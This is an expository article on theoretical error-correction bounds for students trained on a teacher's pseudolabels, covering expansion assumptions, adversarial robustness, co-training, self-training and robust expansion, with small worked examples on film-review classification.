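# Error-correction bounds when only part of the input space is robust

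## What does an error-correction bound promise, and why does it need a robust student?

Machine-learning engineers often train one model on the outputs of another, usually because human labels are expensive, while a crude rule or a small model can label a very large collection of inputs for almost nothing. The model or rule that supplies the labels is the teacher, each label it assigns is a pseudolabel, and the model trained on the pseudolabels is the student. A capable student often ends up more accurate than its teacher, even though the pseudolabels include the teacher's mistakes. Researchers call this effect weak-to-strong generalization.

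An error-correction bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on the student's error rate, based on how often the student disagrees with the teacher, how the inputs lie relative to one another, and how consistently the student answers similar inputs. If this limit is below the teacher's error rate, the student must have corrected some of the teacher's mistakes.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, illustrate their argument with a simple example, classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The teacher is a rule that gives a review a positive pseudolabel if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", a negative one if "horrible" occurs more often, and none otherwise. The rule labels only about 6% of reviews. The student is a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns text into vectors.

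The bounds treat each true class separately. Among the truly negative reviews that have a pseudolabel, those with the correct one form the good set and those with the wrong one form the bad set. For example, a negative review that calls the film an "incredible burden" is in the bad set. The teacher error rate, α, is the bad set's share of the pseudolabeled reviews in that class. It was 0.11 for negative reviews and 0.33 for positive ones, which is a fair reason to treat the classes separately. The theory assumes that α is below one half in every class.

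On the negative reviews, the rule was right 89.5% of the time and the student 95.5%, averaged over five training runs. On the positive reviews, the student's gain was two points, less than the spread between runs. A second student, which was given only word counts, matched the rule's accuracy exactly in both classes and classified every review without a pseudolabel as negative. So learning from pseudolabels doesn't produce correction by itself, and a useful theorem needs a condition that distinguishes the two students.

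Theories of random label noise are little help with this, because the rule makes the same mistake every time the same pattern of words appears. These mistakes don't average out over many reviews, and a student that can detect the pattern can learn the mistake.

### The ceiling that needs no assumptions

Write e for the disagreement, the share of pseudolabelled inputs on which the student's answer differs from the pseudolabel. Engineers can measure e over a whole dataset without any true labels, and training pushes it down. If the student is wrong on a review, then either it contradicted the pseudolabel or the pseudolabel was wrong already. Hence

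student error ≤ e + α.

This ceiling holds for every student and every dataset, but it can never show that the student improves on the teacher, because e is never negative. For the negative film reviews, Lang and colleagues report e = 0.12 and a student error of 0.04, each the worst of five runs. The ceiling is 0.12 + 0.11 = 0.23, about twice the teacher's error rate and nearly six times the student's.

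A little bookkeeping shows what is missing. Let s be the share of pseudolabelled inputs on which the teacher is wrong and the student right: the corrections. The student's mistakes then come from two places. On the bad set it still has α − s of them. On the good set, being wrong and disagreeing with the pseudolabel are the same thing, and since corrections already use up s of the disagreement, at most e − s is left for the good set. Adding the two gives

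student error ≤ e + α − 2s,

with equality when there are only two labels. The baseline is the case s = 0. Nothing in e and α excludes that case, since a student could keep every one of the teacher's mistakes and spend all its disagreement on spoiling good labels. The student is certain to beat the teacher once s exceeds e/2, that is, once more than half of its disagreements are corrections. An error-correction bound is therefore an argument that s cannot be small.

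A bound is vacuous when the maximum student error it allows is at least the teacher's error rate. By that standard, e + α is always vacuous. Inputs without a pseudolabel have no teacher error to compare with, so the baseline is guessing, which has an error rate of one half on a two-label task. A vacuous bound is still true, and the student may still be more accurate than its teacher, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this.

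### Neighbours, expansion and robust inputs

To put a lower bound on s, the theory has to link the inputs the teacher got wrong to inputs it got right, and it does this through neighbourhoods. The neighbourhood of an input is the set of inputs that count as variants of it, such as its fluent paraphrases or everything within a small distance in some vector representation. Any definition is allowed as long as the relation is symmetric, meaning that if one review is a neighbour of another, the second is also a neighbour of the first.

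The "incredible burden" review has a paraphrase that says "horrible burden", and both are negative. The rule mislabels the first and labels the second correctly, so the mislabeled input has a correctly labeled neighbour.

Expansion is the assumption that such links are plentiful. In the form that the weak-to-strong bound uses, it has two parameters, c and q. Take any part of the good set that makes up more than a share q of it. The neighbours of that part must cover, as a share of the bad set, more than c times the part's own share of the good set. With c = 0.8, for instance, any half of the good set must have neighbours in more than 40% of the bad set. (The theorem asks this only of sets that some student in the model class could actually produce, a much smaller collection than all possible sets.)

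A student is robust at an input if it gives every neighbour of that input the same answer it gives the input. This condition is strict, because one paraphrase that gets a different answer breaks it. Machine-learning researchers call this property adversarial robustness.

With these definitions the argument takes four steps.

1. The student is right on some good input, and robust there.
2. A bad input of the same true class is a neighbour of that good input.
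3. Since the student is robust at the good input, it gives the bad input the same answer.
4. That answer is correct for the bad input too, because the two share a true class. The pseudolabel there is wrong, so the student contradicts the teacher exactly where the teacher is mistaken.

Step 1 is easy to satisfy if e is small. A wrong answer on a good input is a disagreement, so the student is right on at least a share 1 − e/(1 − α) of the good set. For the negative film reviews, that is about 86%. Expansion provides step 2 for many inputs at once. Together, the steps imply that the share of the bad set that the student corrects is at least c times the share of the good set on which it is both right and robust, provided that this second share exceeds q. Rewriting this lower bound in terms of e and the share of non-robust inputs gives the weak-to-strong theorem.

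*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2022) makes the argument in the opposite direction, starting from a student's mistake on a bad input. A robust student must repeat that mistake on the good neighbours, where it disagrees with the teacher. In either direction, a student that gives neighbours the same answer cannot fit the teacher's wrong labels without misfitting some of the right ones.

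### Ten reviews, five students

Suppose the rule has labelled ten truly negative reviews, seven correctly (G1 to G7) and three wrongly (B1 to B3), so α = 0.3. B1 is linked to G1, G2 and G3, B2 to G4, G5 and G6, and B3 only to G7. There are no other links. G1 to G3 make up 3/7 of the good set, and their one bad neighbour, B1, makes up 1/3 of the bad set. Dividing 1/3 by 3/7 gives 7/9, and no other part of the good set has a lower ratio, so c is about 0.78 with q = 0.

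If a student is robust everywhere and right on all seven good reviews, its answers on the good reviews determine its answers on the bad ones. G1 determines B1, G4 determines B2, and G7 determines B3, so the student corrects all three mistakes. Its disagreement is 0.3, all of it from these corrections, and its error is zero.

If the student instead copies the rule on B3 and nothing else changes, steps 1 and 2 still hold, since the student is right on G7 and B3 is still its neighbour. Step 3 fails because the student's answer on G7 no longer determines its answer on B3, so the student repeats the teacher's mistake. Both G7 and B3 are now non-robust, since each has a neighbour with a different answer. With symmetric neighbourhoods and the strict definition, every non-robust input has at least one non-robust neighbour.

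The table lists these two students and three others. The non-robust fraction, ρ, is the share of the ten reviews at which the student is not robust.

| Student | ρ | e | s | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all ten | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Wrong on G7 and B3, right on the rest | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Copies the rule on B3, right on the rest | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Copies the rule on B1, right on the rest | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
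| Copies the rule on all ten | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

Any bound has to exclude the perfect copyist in the last row. It fits the pseudolabels best of the five students, and the expansion condition doesn't rule it out, because expansion is a property of the reviews and holds in every row. But the copyist is not robust on any of the ten reviews, since it classifies each one differently from at least one of its neighbours. The bound needs a robust student because copying the teacher is consistent with everything else the theorem assumes.

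The second student is perfectly robust but still wrong on two reviews, because step 1 fails for G7. Training on the pseudolabels would not have prevented this. If the student gives B3 and G7 the same answer, either answer would contradict one pseudolabel. Around B1, the right answer contradicts one pseudolabel and the wrong answer contradicts three, so training favours the right answer. Since the first two students share the same α, e, c and ρ, no valid ceiling computed from those four numbers can go below 0.2 on this example. A ceiling of 0.2 would still be better than the teacher's 0.3.

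The two partial copyists have the same disagreement and the same error, but one has twice the non-robust fraction of the other because B1 has more good neighbours than B3. So ρ does not measure the number of lost corrections. A student can also be right on a non-robust input. For example, a student that got B3 right and G7 wrong would have the same two non-robust reviews as the student that copied the rule on B3. The four steps do not distinguish between these cases, so a valid bound has to allow for the worst of them.

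### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Three symbols in this literature describe the student's consistency. The neighbour tolerance, η, is the largest share of an input's neighbours that may receive a different answer from the input itself while the input still counts as robust. The analyst chooses this threshold, and everything above took η = 0. The non-robust fraction, ρ, is the share of inputs that exceed the threshold, so a value of ρ is hard to interpret without knowing η. The average inconsistency, γ, is the probability that the student answers differently on a random input and a random neighbour of it, and it involves no threshold.

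Even when γ is small, ρ can be 0 or 1 depending on η. Suppose every review has fifty paraphrases and the student changes its answer on exactly one of them, so γ is 0.02. Then ρ is 1 at η = 0, because every review counts as non-robust, but it falls to 0 at η = 0.02, because every review passes.

Markov's inequality relates the three quantities. If the average inconsistency is γ, the fraction ρ of inputs with inconsistency above η is at most γ/η. With γ = 0.02 and η = 0.1, at most a fifth of inputs are non-robust. With η = 0.02, all of them could be, and at η = 0 the inequality gives no bound. A low average inconsistency therefore doesn't, on its own, guarantee the strict robustness that the four steps used. Raising η makes it easier to keep ρ small, but it requires a stronger expansion assumption, one that still holds after some links are removed.

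The minimum set size, q, is part of the expansion assumption, which requires only sets larger than q to expand. It doesn't depend on the student's consistency, so it would stay the same even if the student were robust at every input. If we deleted the link between G7 and B3 in the example, G7 on its own would reach no bad review. Expansion could then hold only if q were at least 1/7, which is G7's share of the good set.

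### Co-training, where robustness came for free

The oldest version of this argument did not need the concept of robustness. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) considered inputs that come with two descriptions, or views. Their example was a web page, which one can classify from the words on the page or from the words in the links that point to it. They assumed that either view alone determines the label and that the two always agree. They also assumed that the views are independent once the label is known, so among faculty home pages, for example, the words in the links give no information about the words on the page.

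Lang and colleagues restate this in terms of neighbourhoods. The teacher uses only the first view and the student only the second, and two inputs are neighbours if they share the second view. The student therefore makes the same prediction on neighbours regardless of what it has learned, so it is robust at every input and ρ = 0. The independence assumption gives the best possible expansion, c = 1 with q = 0.

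The guarantee in this ideal case follows from a short calculation. Given the true class, the student's mistakes are independent of the teacher's. Call the student's error rate p. With two labels, the student and the teacher disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

e = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α, which gives p = (e − α)/(1 − 2α).

With more than two labels, the right-hand side becomes an upper limit on p. With two labels and α = 0.3, a student with disagreement e = 0.3 makes no mistakes, and one with e = 0.38 has an error rate of p = 0.2. The student is more accurate than the teacher if e is below 0.42. It cannot reduce e below α, because it has no access to whatever misled the teacher.

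Independence between views is a demanding assumption for real data, and Balcan, Blum and Yang replaced it with a weaker expansion condition in *Co-Training and Expansion*. In their version, two learners, one per view, take turns labelling examples for each other. Their main theorem still requires views that never conflict, and it adds the strong assumption that the learners are never "confident but wrong". They relaxed both assumptions only in a heuristic analysis, in which a small fraction of examples has views that point to different labels. (They call this fraction η, which is unrelated to the neighbour tolerance.) The analysis predicts that the confidently labelled region at first grows exponentially while its purity falls linearly, and that purity drops fast once the region has covered most of what it can reach.

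Neither of these analyses has a term for a student that answers two neighbours differently, because a learner confined to one view can't do so. The bounds of Wei and colleagues and of Lang and colleagues both include a penalty term for this behaviour, which is possible when the student reads the whole input.

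## How does the self-training bound account for non-robust inputs?

Wei and colleagues proved a theorem that gives an upper bound on the student's error in self-training, their name for training on pseudolabels. Inconsistency contributes a multiple of a non-robust fraction to this bound. In the theorem's main form, the fraction is the share of inputs on which the true labelling is not robust. A supporting lemma contains the student's own non-robust fraction instead, and this lemma is the result to use for an actual trained student.

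### Variations, neighbours and the consistency loss

The analyst first fixes a set of allowed variations for each input. Wei and colleagues include everything within a small distance r of some altered copy of the input, such as a cropped image. Two inputs are neighbours if they share a variation. For example, two film reviews would be neighbours if some third text were a light rewording of both.

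A classifier's consistency loss is the share of inputs for which at least one allowed variation changes the classifier's answer. For a student, this equals the non-robust fraction ρ when the neighbour tolerance is zero.

Robustness here covers an input's variations, but a neighbour can be two steps away, connected through a variation that both inputs share. A student's answer therefore carries over from one neighbour to the other only if the student is robust at both. In Lang and colleagues' set-up, robustness covers the whole neighbourhood, so the student needs to be robust at only one of the two.

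The theorem makes two assumptions about the data. One, class expansion, requires any small set of inputs from one class to have a neighbourhood within that class at least κ times as large as the set. A set is small if it is no larger than the teacher's error rate in its worst class, and the neighbourhood includes the set itself. With κ = 4, the neighbourhood of any 5% of the negative reviews must contain at least 20% of the negative reviews.

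The other assumption, separation, limits how often an allowed variation changes an input's true class. If deleting the word "not" counted as a light rewording, many reviews would have a variation with the opposite true label. The share of inputs that have a variation in a different true class is the consistency loss of the true labelling, treated as a classifier. Wei and colleagues write μ for an upper limit on this share and expect it to be very small.

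Both assumptions are about the full population of possible inputs. Examples in a finite collection usually lie too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues therefore used images from BigGAN, a network that generates pictures, and searched everything it could produce for neighbours. They show misclassified images next to correctly classified neighbours found this way, while the nearest images in a training set of 100,000 are much further away. These examples make the assumption plausible for images, but they can't establish a value for κ.

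### The theorem for an ideally trained student

Let α now be the teacher's error rate over all classes together. Theorem 4.3 requires κ above 3 and a teacher error rate below one third in every class. For a student that minimises a particular training loss, it then gives

student error ≤ 2α/(κ − 1) + 2κμ/(κ − 1).

With κ = 6, the bound is 0.4α + 2.4μ. If the classes are perfectly separated, self-training must remove at least 60% of the teacher's errors.

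The proof works for any κ above 1, and the condition on κ only keeps the theorem from being vacuous. At κ = 3 the first term equals α, so the bound is no better than the teacher's error even when μ is zero. The condition also requires the teacher's error to be below one third. No neighbourhood can be larger than the class it belongs to, so Wei and colleagues cap κ at one divided by the teacher's error rate in its worst class, and this cap is above 3 only if that error rate is below one third.

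Because of the cap on κ, the theorem guarantees the smallest proportional improvement for students of the weakest teachers. If the teacher is wrong on 30% of every class, κ can't exceed 3.33, and the first term is at least 0.86α however well connected the data are. If the teacher is wrong on only 10%, κ could be as high as 10, which would reduce the first term to 0.22α.

κ depends on how broadly the analyst defines a variation. Wei and colleagues calculate it for classes shaped like round Gaussian clouds. If the radius r is half the cloud's standard deviation in any one direction, κ is 1.5, which is too small for Theorem 4.3. Tripling the radius gives κ = 6 for sets of up to 16% of a class, which is enough if the teacher's error rate stays below 16%. But a larger radius also adds variations, which can raise but never lower the consistency loss of both the student and the true labelling, so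 the analyst can't choose κ and ρ separately.

### Why the true labelling's inconsistency appears

It looks odd that μ is in the ceiling and ρ is not, since the student is what gets trained. The reason lies in the training loss:

L = e·(κ + 1)/(κ − 1) + 2κρ/(κ − 1) − α.

The first term penalises disagreement with the teacher, the second penalises inconsistency, and the last is a constant that does not affect which student does best. Wei and colleagues prove in Lemma 4.2 that any student's error is at most its own value of L.

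The true labelling is itself a candidate student. It disagrees with the teacher exactly where the teacher is wrong, so its e equals α, and its non-robust fraction is at most μ. Its loss is therefore at most 2α/(κ − 1) + 2κμ/(κ − 1). A student that minimises L has a loss no higher than this, and its error is no higher than its loss, which proves the theorem.

When κ = 6 and α = 0.15, the true labelling has a loss of at most 0.06 + 2.4μ. A student that copies every pseudolabel has an error of 0.15, so by the lemma its loss is at least 0.15. If μ is 0.01, the true labelling's loss is at most 0.084, so the copying student can't be the minimiser. That student agrees perfectly with the teacher, but its inconsistency raises its loss by more than the agreement lowers it.

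This argument needs the minimum to range over a set of classifiers that includes the true labelling, and it needs training to reach that minimum. Lang and colleagues also note that the weights in L depend on κ, so an engineer would have to know the expansion factor before training. Ordinary training on pseudolabels minimises something other than L. For a student trained that way, a tiny μ is no evidence that ρ is small, and Theorem 4.3 doesn't apply.

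### The version for any student

Lemma 4.2 does apply, because it places no condition on how the student was trained:

student error ≤ e·(κ + 1)/(κ − 1) + 2κρ/(κ − 1) − α.

If the student's disagreement equals α, this bound is the same as the one in Theorem 4.3, with ρ in place of μ. The coefficient of ρ is just under 3 when κ is just above 3, and it falls towards 2 as κ grows. Each extra percentage point of non-robust inputs therefore raises the bound by between two and three percentage points.

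Within one true class, a bad input is a survivor if the student is robust there and still wrong. The proof shows by contradiction that v, the survivors' share of the class, is at most (e + ρ)/(κ − 1).

1. By class expansion, the survivors' neighbourhood makes up at least κv of the class. At most α of that lies in the bad set, so at least κv − α lies in the good set.
2. The student is either non-robust at such a good neighbour or robust there. If it is robust, it gives the neighbour the survivor's wrong answer. The pseudolabel of a good input is right, so the student disagrees with it.
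3. The bad inputs that are not survivors make up α − v. At each of them the student is either non-robust or right, and being right on a bad input means disagreeing with the pseudolabel.
4. Inputs that are non-robust or in disagreement therefore make up at least (κv − α) + (α − v) = (κ − 1)v, which is more than e + ρ by assumption. But the two kinds together can't make up more than e + ρ. This is the contradiction.

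In words, if too many robust mistakes survived, their neighbours would have forced more disagreement than the engineer observed. (Wei and colleagues take a longer route, with a second form of expansion and a separate case for large e + ρ, and arrive at the same constants.)

The rest is the bookkeeping from the start of this subject. The student's mistakes on the bad set are the survivors plus, at worst, every non-robust input, so the corrected share s is at least α − v − ρ. Putting this into the ceiling e + α − 2s gives

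student error ≤ e − α + 2v + 2ρ ≤ e − α + 2(e + ρ)/(κ − 1) + 2ρ.

Collecting terms gives e the coefficient 1 + 2/(κ − 1) = (κ + 1)/(κ − 1) and ρ the coefficient 2 + 2/(κ − 1) = 2κ/(κ − 1), as in the lemma.

The calculation also explains the coefficient of ρ. A non-robust bad input may keep the teacher's mistake, which adds one error. The disagreement that would have corrected that mistake can then make a good label wrong, which adds a second error. The remaining 2/(κ − 1) arises because non-robust inputs also allow more survivors in step 4.

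The bound is somewhat loose. The doubled part of the penalty only needs to count the non-robust inputs in the bad set, but the proof uses ρ, which covers all non-robust inputs, because the bad set can't be identified without true labels. A student whose non-robust inputs are mostly in the good set will have a lower error than the bound.

The ρ in the lemma, like κ, refers to the whole population, so an engineer who has tested only the training inputs still has to bound it. Wei and colleagues provide a way to do this for neural networks. The engineer counts the training inputs where some variation brings the network within a margin t of changing its answer, not just those where a variation changes it. They prove in Theorem 3.7 that, with high probability, the population's ρ is at most this count plus terms that shrink with the square root of the number of training inputs. The main term of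 these also grows with the size of the network's weights.

### A limit the student has to meet first

Lang and colleagues' Theorem C.2 restates the more general theorem from the appendix of Wei and colleagues in terms of the expansion factor c. It uses expansion from the bad set to the good set, meaning that if a part of the bad set is larger than a share q, its neighbours must cover a share of the good set that is more than c times the part's share of the bad set. The good set is larger than the bad set, so the corresponding ratio of actual amounts, g = c(1 − α)/α, is larger than c. The theorem requires g to exceed 1, so that every sufficiently large part of the bad set has good neighbours that outweigh it.

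Let d be the share of inputs at which the student is non-robust, or disagrees with the pseudolabel, or both. If

d ≤ α(1 + q(g − 1)),

then

student error ≤ 2(qα + ρ) + e − α.

The proof uses the same contradiction. If survivors made up more than a fraction q of the bad set, their good neighbours and the remaining bad inputs would make d exceed the limit. (One line of the printed proof has an intersection sign where it needs a union, but the argument holds once this is corrected.) Survivors are therefore at most a fraction qα of the class, and the same calculation as before gives the ceiling.

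In this version, each percentage point of the non-robust fraction ρ raises the ceiling by two percentage points. A larger ρ also raises d, because every non-robust input counts toward d whether or not the student agrees with the teacher on it. Once d passes the limit, the theorem gives no ceiling.

The ten film reviews from earlier, with α = 0.3, show both effects. Any two of the three bad reviews have at least four good neighbours between them, so expansion holds with q = 1/3 and c = 0.85. Then g is 1.98 and the limit on d is 0.398.

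| Student | d | Ceiling from Theorem C.2 | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all ten | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Wrong on G7 and B3, right on the rest | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Copies the rule on B3, right on the rest | 0.4 | none | 0.1 |
| Copies the rule on B1, right on the rest | 0.6 | none | 0.1 |
| Copies the rule on all ten | 1 | none | 0.3 |

For the two students that are robust everywhere, the error bound is 0.2. One of them has exactly that error rate, so the bound is as tight as possible. The student that copies the rule on B3 has an error rate twenty points below the teacher's, but it slightly exceeds the theorem's limit, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Raising q to 0.4 raises the limit to 0.418, which is enough to include this student, but the error bound is then 2(0.12 + 0.2) + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.54, which is vacuous.

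That adjustment works in general. An analyst can choose q to suit the student, because expansion that holds above one size also holds above any larger size. A larger q loosens the limit but adds 2qα to the ceiling. If c stays the same and the limit binds, then with the smallest q that lets the student meet the limit, each unit of ρ adds as much as 2 + 2/(g − 1) to the ceiling, which has the same form as the coefficient in Lemma 4.2. Wei and colleagues in effect choose q this way inside their proof, which is why their lemma has no limit on d.

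The freedom to choose q also weakens one of Lang and colleagues' objections to the theorem. For co-training with independent views, they set q = 0 and c = 1. The limit on d is then α, which is also the lowest possible disagreement, so the theorem covers only a student that reaches this minimum exactly. Training on a finite sample can't guarantee such a student. With q = 0.2, however, the theorem covers the earlier co-training student, which had α = 0.3, e = 0.38 and an error rate of 0.2. The limit rises to 0.38, and the ceiling is 0.12 + 0.38 − 0.3 = 0.2, which equals the student's error rate. The same choice works for other values of e.

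A stronger objection comes from the measured values of c. For the positive film reviews, g is above 1 only if c is above 0.49, but Lang and colleagues measured 0.32, so Theorem C.2 doesn't apply there, however robust the student is. For the negative reviews, c has to be above 0.12 and they measured 0.17, which makes g about 1.4. If c stays at that value, the limit on d is at most 0.15 for any q. Disagreement alone accounted for 0.12 in the worst of the five runs, so only about 3% of the reviews could be non-robust without also being disagreements. The measured values of c are estimates, because they come from a heuristic search over trained students.

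### A cap on inconsistency in place of a penalty

The bound in Theorem 4.3 includes part of the teacher's error even if μ is zero, because the training loss lets a student agree more with the teacher by being less consistent. Wei and colleagues noted that stronger expansion would give better guarantees for students with a low consistency loss. They had already proved a similar result for learning without pseudolabels, where the error is at most a multiple of μ once the learned groups are matched to the right class names.

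Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, developed this idea for students that do have a teacher. They mainly studied a teacher trained on one population and a student that has to work on another, but the theory also covers a single population. The engineer sets a cap μ on the consistency loss, discards every student above it, and picks the remaining student that disagrees least with the teacher. The cap must be high enough that the true labelling's consistency loss does not exceed it.

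For a single population, their bound is

student error ≤ M · 4μ/m, where M is the larger of (κ + 1)/(κ − 1) and 3.

Here m is the teacher's margin. The data fall into subpopulations with one true label each, such as the breeds within the class of dogs. In every subpopulation, the teacher must give the right label more often than any other label, by at least m. With two labels, m is one minus twice the teacher's error rate in its worst subpopulation. Expansion must hold for sets of up to half a subpopulation, much larger than Wei and colleagues need for Theorem 4.3, but any κ above 1 is enough.

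The teacher's error rate has no term of its own in this bound, and it affects the ceiling only through m. As μ goes to zero, so does the ceiling, even for a poor teacher. The proof has two parts:

- **Within a subpopulation, the student gives nearly everyone the same answer.** Consider the robust inputs that get a minority answer. Any neighbour of theirs outside that group must be non-robust, since a robust neighbour would share their answer. Expansion says there are many such neighbours if the group is large, and the cap says there are few non-robust inputs, so all the inputs with minority answers together make up at most Mμ.
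- **The majority answer is usually the right one.** If the student settled on a wrong answer for a subpopulation, it would disagree with the teacher there more often than the true labelling does, by roughly m. The true labelling is among the candidates and the student has the least disagreement of them all, so this can happen only on subpopulations with a small total share.

The teacher only has to favour the right label within each subpopulation, so its individual mistakes average out. However, the bound rises steeply with μ. Since M is at least 3, the coefficient of μ is at least 12/m. For a two-label teacher that is wrong on 30% of every subpopulation, m is 0.4 and the coefficient is at least 30, so when μ is 1%, the bound on the student's error is already at least 30%, the teacher's own error rate. When the student is applied to a different population, the 4 in the formula becomes an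 8, and a further factor r accounts for subpopulations that are more common in the new population than in the old one.

Cai and colleagues also state a version for a weaker expansion condition, which applies only to sets above a minimum size q. As printed, their Theorem 2.2 multiplies the error bound by an extra μ, so the bound goes to zero as μ does. Their lemmas give 8r(2·max(q, μ) + μ)/m without that factor, as does their later finite-sample theorem, apart from its sampling terms. If the version without the factor is correct, the bound for a perfectly consistent student is still 16rq/m, because errors confined to very small sets can remain.

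Cai and colleagues trained image classifiers with FixMatch, a method that penalizes a network for giving different answers to a lightly altered and a heavily altered copy of an image. On a task where the new population had different subclasses from the old one, accuracy rose to 72.6%, from 56.7% for a network trained on the old population alone. This is good evidence that consistency training helps, but it doesn't test the bound. The bound uses μ, a cap on the share of inputs where at least one allowed variation changes the answer. FixMatch adds a penalty to the training loss instead of setting a cap, and it compares only two copies of an image at a time.

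## What changes when a point may disagree with some of its neighbours?

Under the strict definition, an input is not robust if even one of its neighbours gets a different answer. A long film review has an enormous number of paraphrases, and few trained students could give all of them the same answer. Lang and colleagues also point out that students correct their teachers without adversarial training, the usual way of enforcing strict robustness, and that adding it seems to help little. A theorem that covered only strictly robust students would not explain most of these corrections. Lang and colleagues therefore count an input as robust even if a small share of its neighbours get a different answer. This requires a stronger expansion assumption about the data.

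### Inconsistency as a share of link weight

For a given student and input x, let r(x) be the probability that the student gives different answers on x and a random neighbour of x. The student is η-robust at x if r(x) is at most η. The non-robust fraction ρ is the share of inputs at which the student is not η-robust.

The random neighbour comes from the population, so common neighbours count more than rare ones. In the earlier example of a student that changes its answer on one of fifty paraphrases, r is 0.02 only if all fifty are equally common. If that one paraphrase is as common as the other 49 together, r is 0.5.

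Lang and colleagues describe this with a weighted graph. Every input is a node, every pair of neighbours is linked, and a link's weight is the product of the two inputs' probabilities. All the links at x share the factor P(x), which cancels when we compare them, so r(x) is the share of the link weight at x that leads to neighbours with a different answer.

Under the strict definition, a disagreement between two neighbours makes both non-robust, but with a tolerance it may make only one of them non-robust. For example, if a rare review disagrees with a very common one, the disagreement can account for most of the link weight at the rare review and almost none at the common one.

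### A graph that depends on light links

Suppose a class has four texts. G1 and G2 have correct pseudolabels and each makes up 48% of the class. B1 and B2 have wrong ones and each makes up 2%, so α = 0.04. There are three links. G1–G2 has a weight of 0.48 × 0.48 = 0.2304, and G1–B1 and G2–B2 each have a weight of 0.48 × 0.02 = 0.0096.

By the ordinary definition, this class expands perfectly, with expansion factor c = 1 and q = 0. G1 and G2 are each half of the good set. Each reaches half of the bad set, and together they reach all of it.

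A student that copies every pseudolabel disagrees at G1 only with B1, which has 4% of the link weight there, and G2 is in the same position. With η = 0.04, this student is therefore both right and robust on the whole good set. If the earlier argument still held, the student would correct at least c times the share of the good set on which it is both right and robust, which here amounts to the whole bad set. It actually corrects none of the bad set, so the theorem is false when a tolerance is combined with ordinary expansion.

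The repair is to measure a neighbourhood after discarding its lightest links. Let U be a set of inputs and A the set it should reach, and write w(V, U) for the total weight of the links between V and U. The η-robust neighbourhood size of U in A is

P₁₋η(U, A) = the smallest P(V | A) among all sets V with w(V, U) ≥ (1 − η) · w(N(U), U),

where N(U) is the full neighbourhood of U. In words, V must keep at least a share 1 − η of the link weight at U while containing as little of A as possible. Robust expansion requires this size to be more than c times U's share of its own set, for every U above the minimum size q. As before, only sets that some student in the model class could produce have to satisfy it.

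In the four-text class, the links at U = {G1, G2} have a total weight of 0.48, counting the G1–G2 link once from each end. B1's link and B2's link are each 2% of that total.

- For η below 0.02, V has to include both bad texts, and c stays at 1.
- From η = 0.02, V can omit one of them, and c drops to 0.5.
- From η = 0.04, V can omit both, and c is 0.

The last case uses the tolerance at which the copyist counted as robust on the whole good set. At that tolerance c = 0, so the theorem no longer guarantees any correction.

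### Origins in graph theory

The idea is older than its use in machine learning. Kannan, Lovász and Montenegro (2006), in *Blocking Conductance and Mixing in Random Walks*, studied how many steps a random walk needs before its position hardly depends on where it started. A walk spreads faster if each set of states has many different exits, so they wanted to measure a set's boundary by its size as well as by the flow across it. They noted that counting every state with a possible exit would be too sensitive to transitions of tiny probability, so they instead took the smallest part of the set that accounts for half of the flow out of it.

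Kwok, Lau and Lee (2015) defined robust vertex expansion in *Improved Cheeger's Inequality and Analysis of Local Graph Partitioning using Vertex Expansion*. It is the size of the smallest group of nodes outside a set that receives at least half of the link weight leaving the set, divided by the size of the set. They showed that when this ratio is large, a standard algorithm for cutting a graph in two does better than the classical guarantee suggests. They also explained that the ordinary ratio can change greatly when the graph barely changes, because adding a link of negligible weight between every pair of nodes makes every node a neighbour of every other.

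*Higher-Order Cheeger Inequality for Partitioning with Buffers* (Makarychev, Makarychev and colleagues, 2023), which shares an author, Vijayaraghavan, with the weak-to-strong theory, uses a related device. It gives each set a small buffer of outside nodes and doesn't count links into the buffer towards the set's expansion. This approach limits the size of the discarded set of nodes and measures how much link weight survives, whereas robust expansion fixes the link weight to be kept and finds how small a set of nodes can hold it.

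Lang and colleagues' definition differs from these in two ways that matter for the error bounds. First, Kwok and colleagues could replace their constant of one half by 0.99 and still get similar results, but in the error bounds η also determines which students count as robust, and changing it changes both sides of the theorem. Second, robust vertex expansion counts only links that leave the set, while Lang and colleagues count all the link weight at U, including links from U to itself and to inputs outside the target set.

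### The one new step in the proofs

The extension to η-robust students depends on Lemma B.2 of Lang and colleagues. Let U be any set of inputs at which the student is η-robust. Call a link agreeing if the student gives both ends the same answer, and let Ñ(U) be the set of inputs with at least one agreeing link to U. By the lemma, the links between Ñ(U) and U account for at least a fraction 1 − η of the link weight at U.

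1. At each input in U, the disagreeing links have at most a share η of the link weight. This is the definition of η-robustness.
2. Adding this up over U, the disagreeing links have at most a share η of the total, so the agreeing links have at least 1 − η.
3. Every agreeing link at U leads to an input in Ñ(U). The links between Ñ(U) and U therefore include all the agreeing ones, which proves the lemma.

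An input in Ñ(U) may also have a disagreeing link to another member of U. The sum then includes that link's weight, which can only increase the total.

By the lemma, Ñ(U) is one of the sets V in the definition of the robust neighbourhood size, so it contains at least a share P₁₋η(U, A) of the target set. Under robust expansion, this share is more than c times U's own share. The strict proofs used the full neighbourhood N(U) here, because all the neighbours of U received the same answers as U. Replacing N(U) with Ñ(U) is the only change the proofs need.

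For the weak-to-strong bound, U is the set of good inputs at which the student is right and η-robust. The student gives any bad input in Ñ(U) the same answer as some input in U. The two inputs have the same true class, so the answer is right and the student has corrected the bad input's pseudolabel. For the self-training bound, U is the set of survivors, the bad inputs at which the student is η-robust and still wrong. The student gives any good input in Ñ(U) the same wrong answer as some input in U, so it disagrees with the good input's pseudolabel. The rest of each proof does not use neighbours, so it is the same with or without a tolerance.

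Theorem C.3 extends the self-training bound to this case. It has the same conditions as Theorem C.2, including the limit on d, and the same upper bound, 2(qα + ρ) + e − α. The only changes are that c is now the robust expansion factor from the bad set to the good set, and that ρ and d are now defined using η-robustness.

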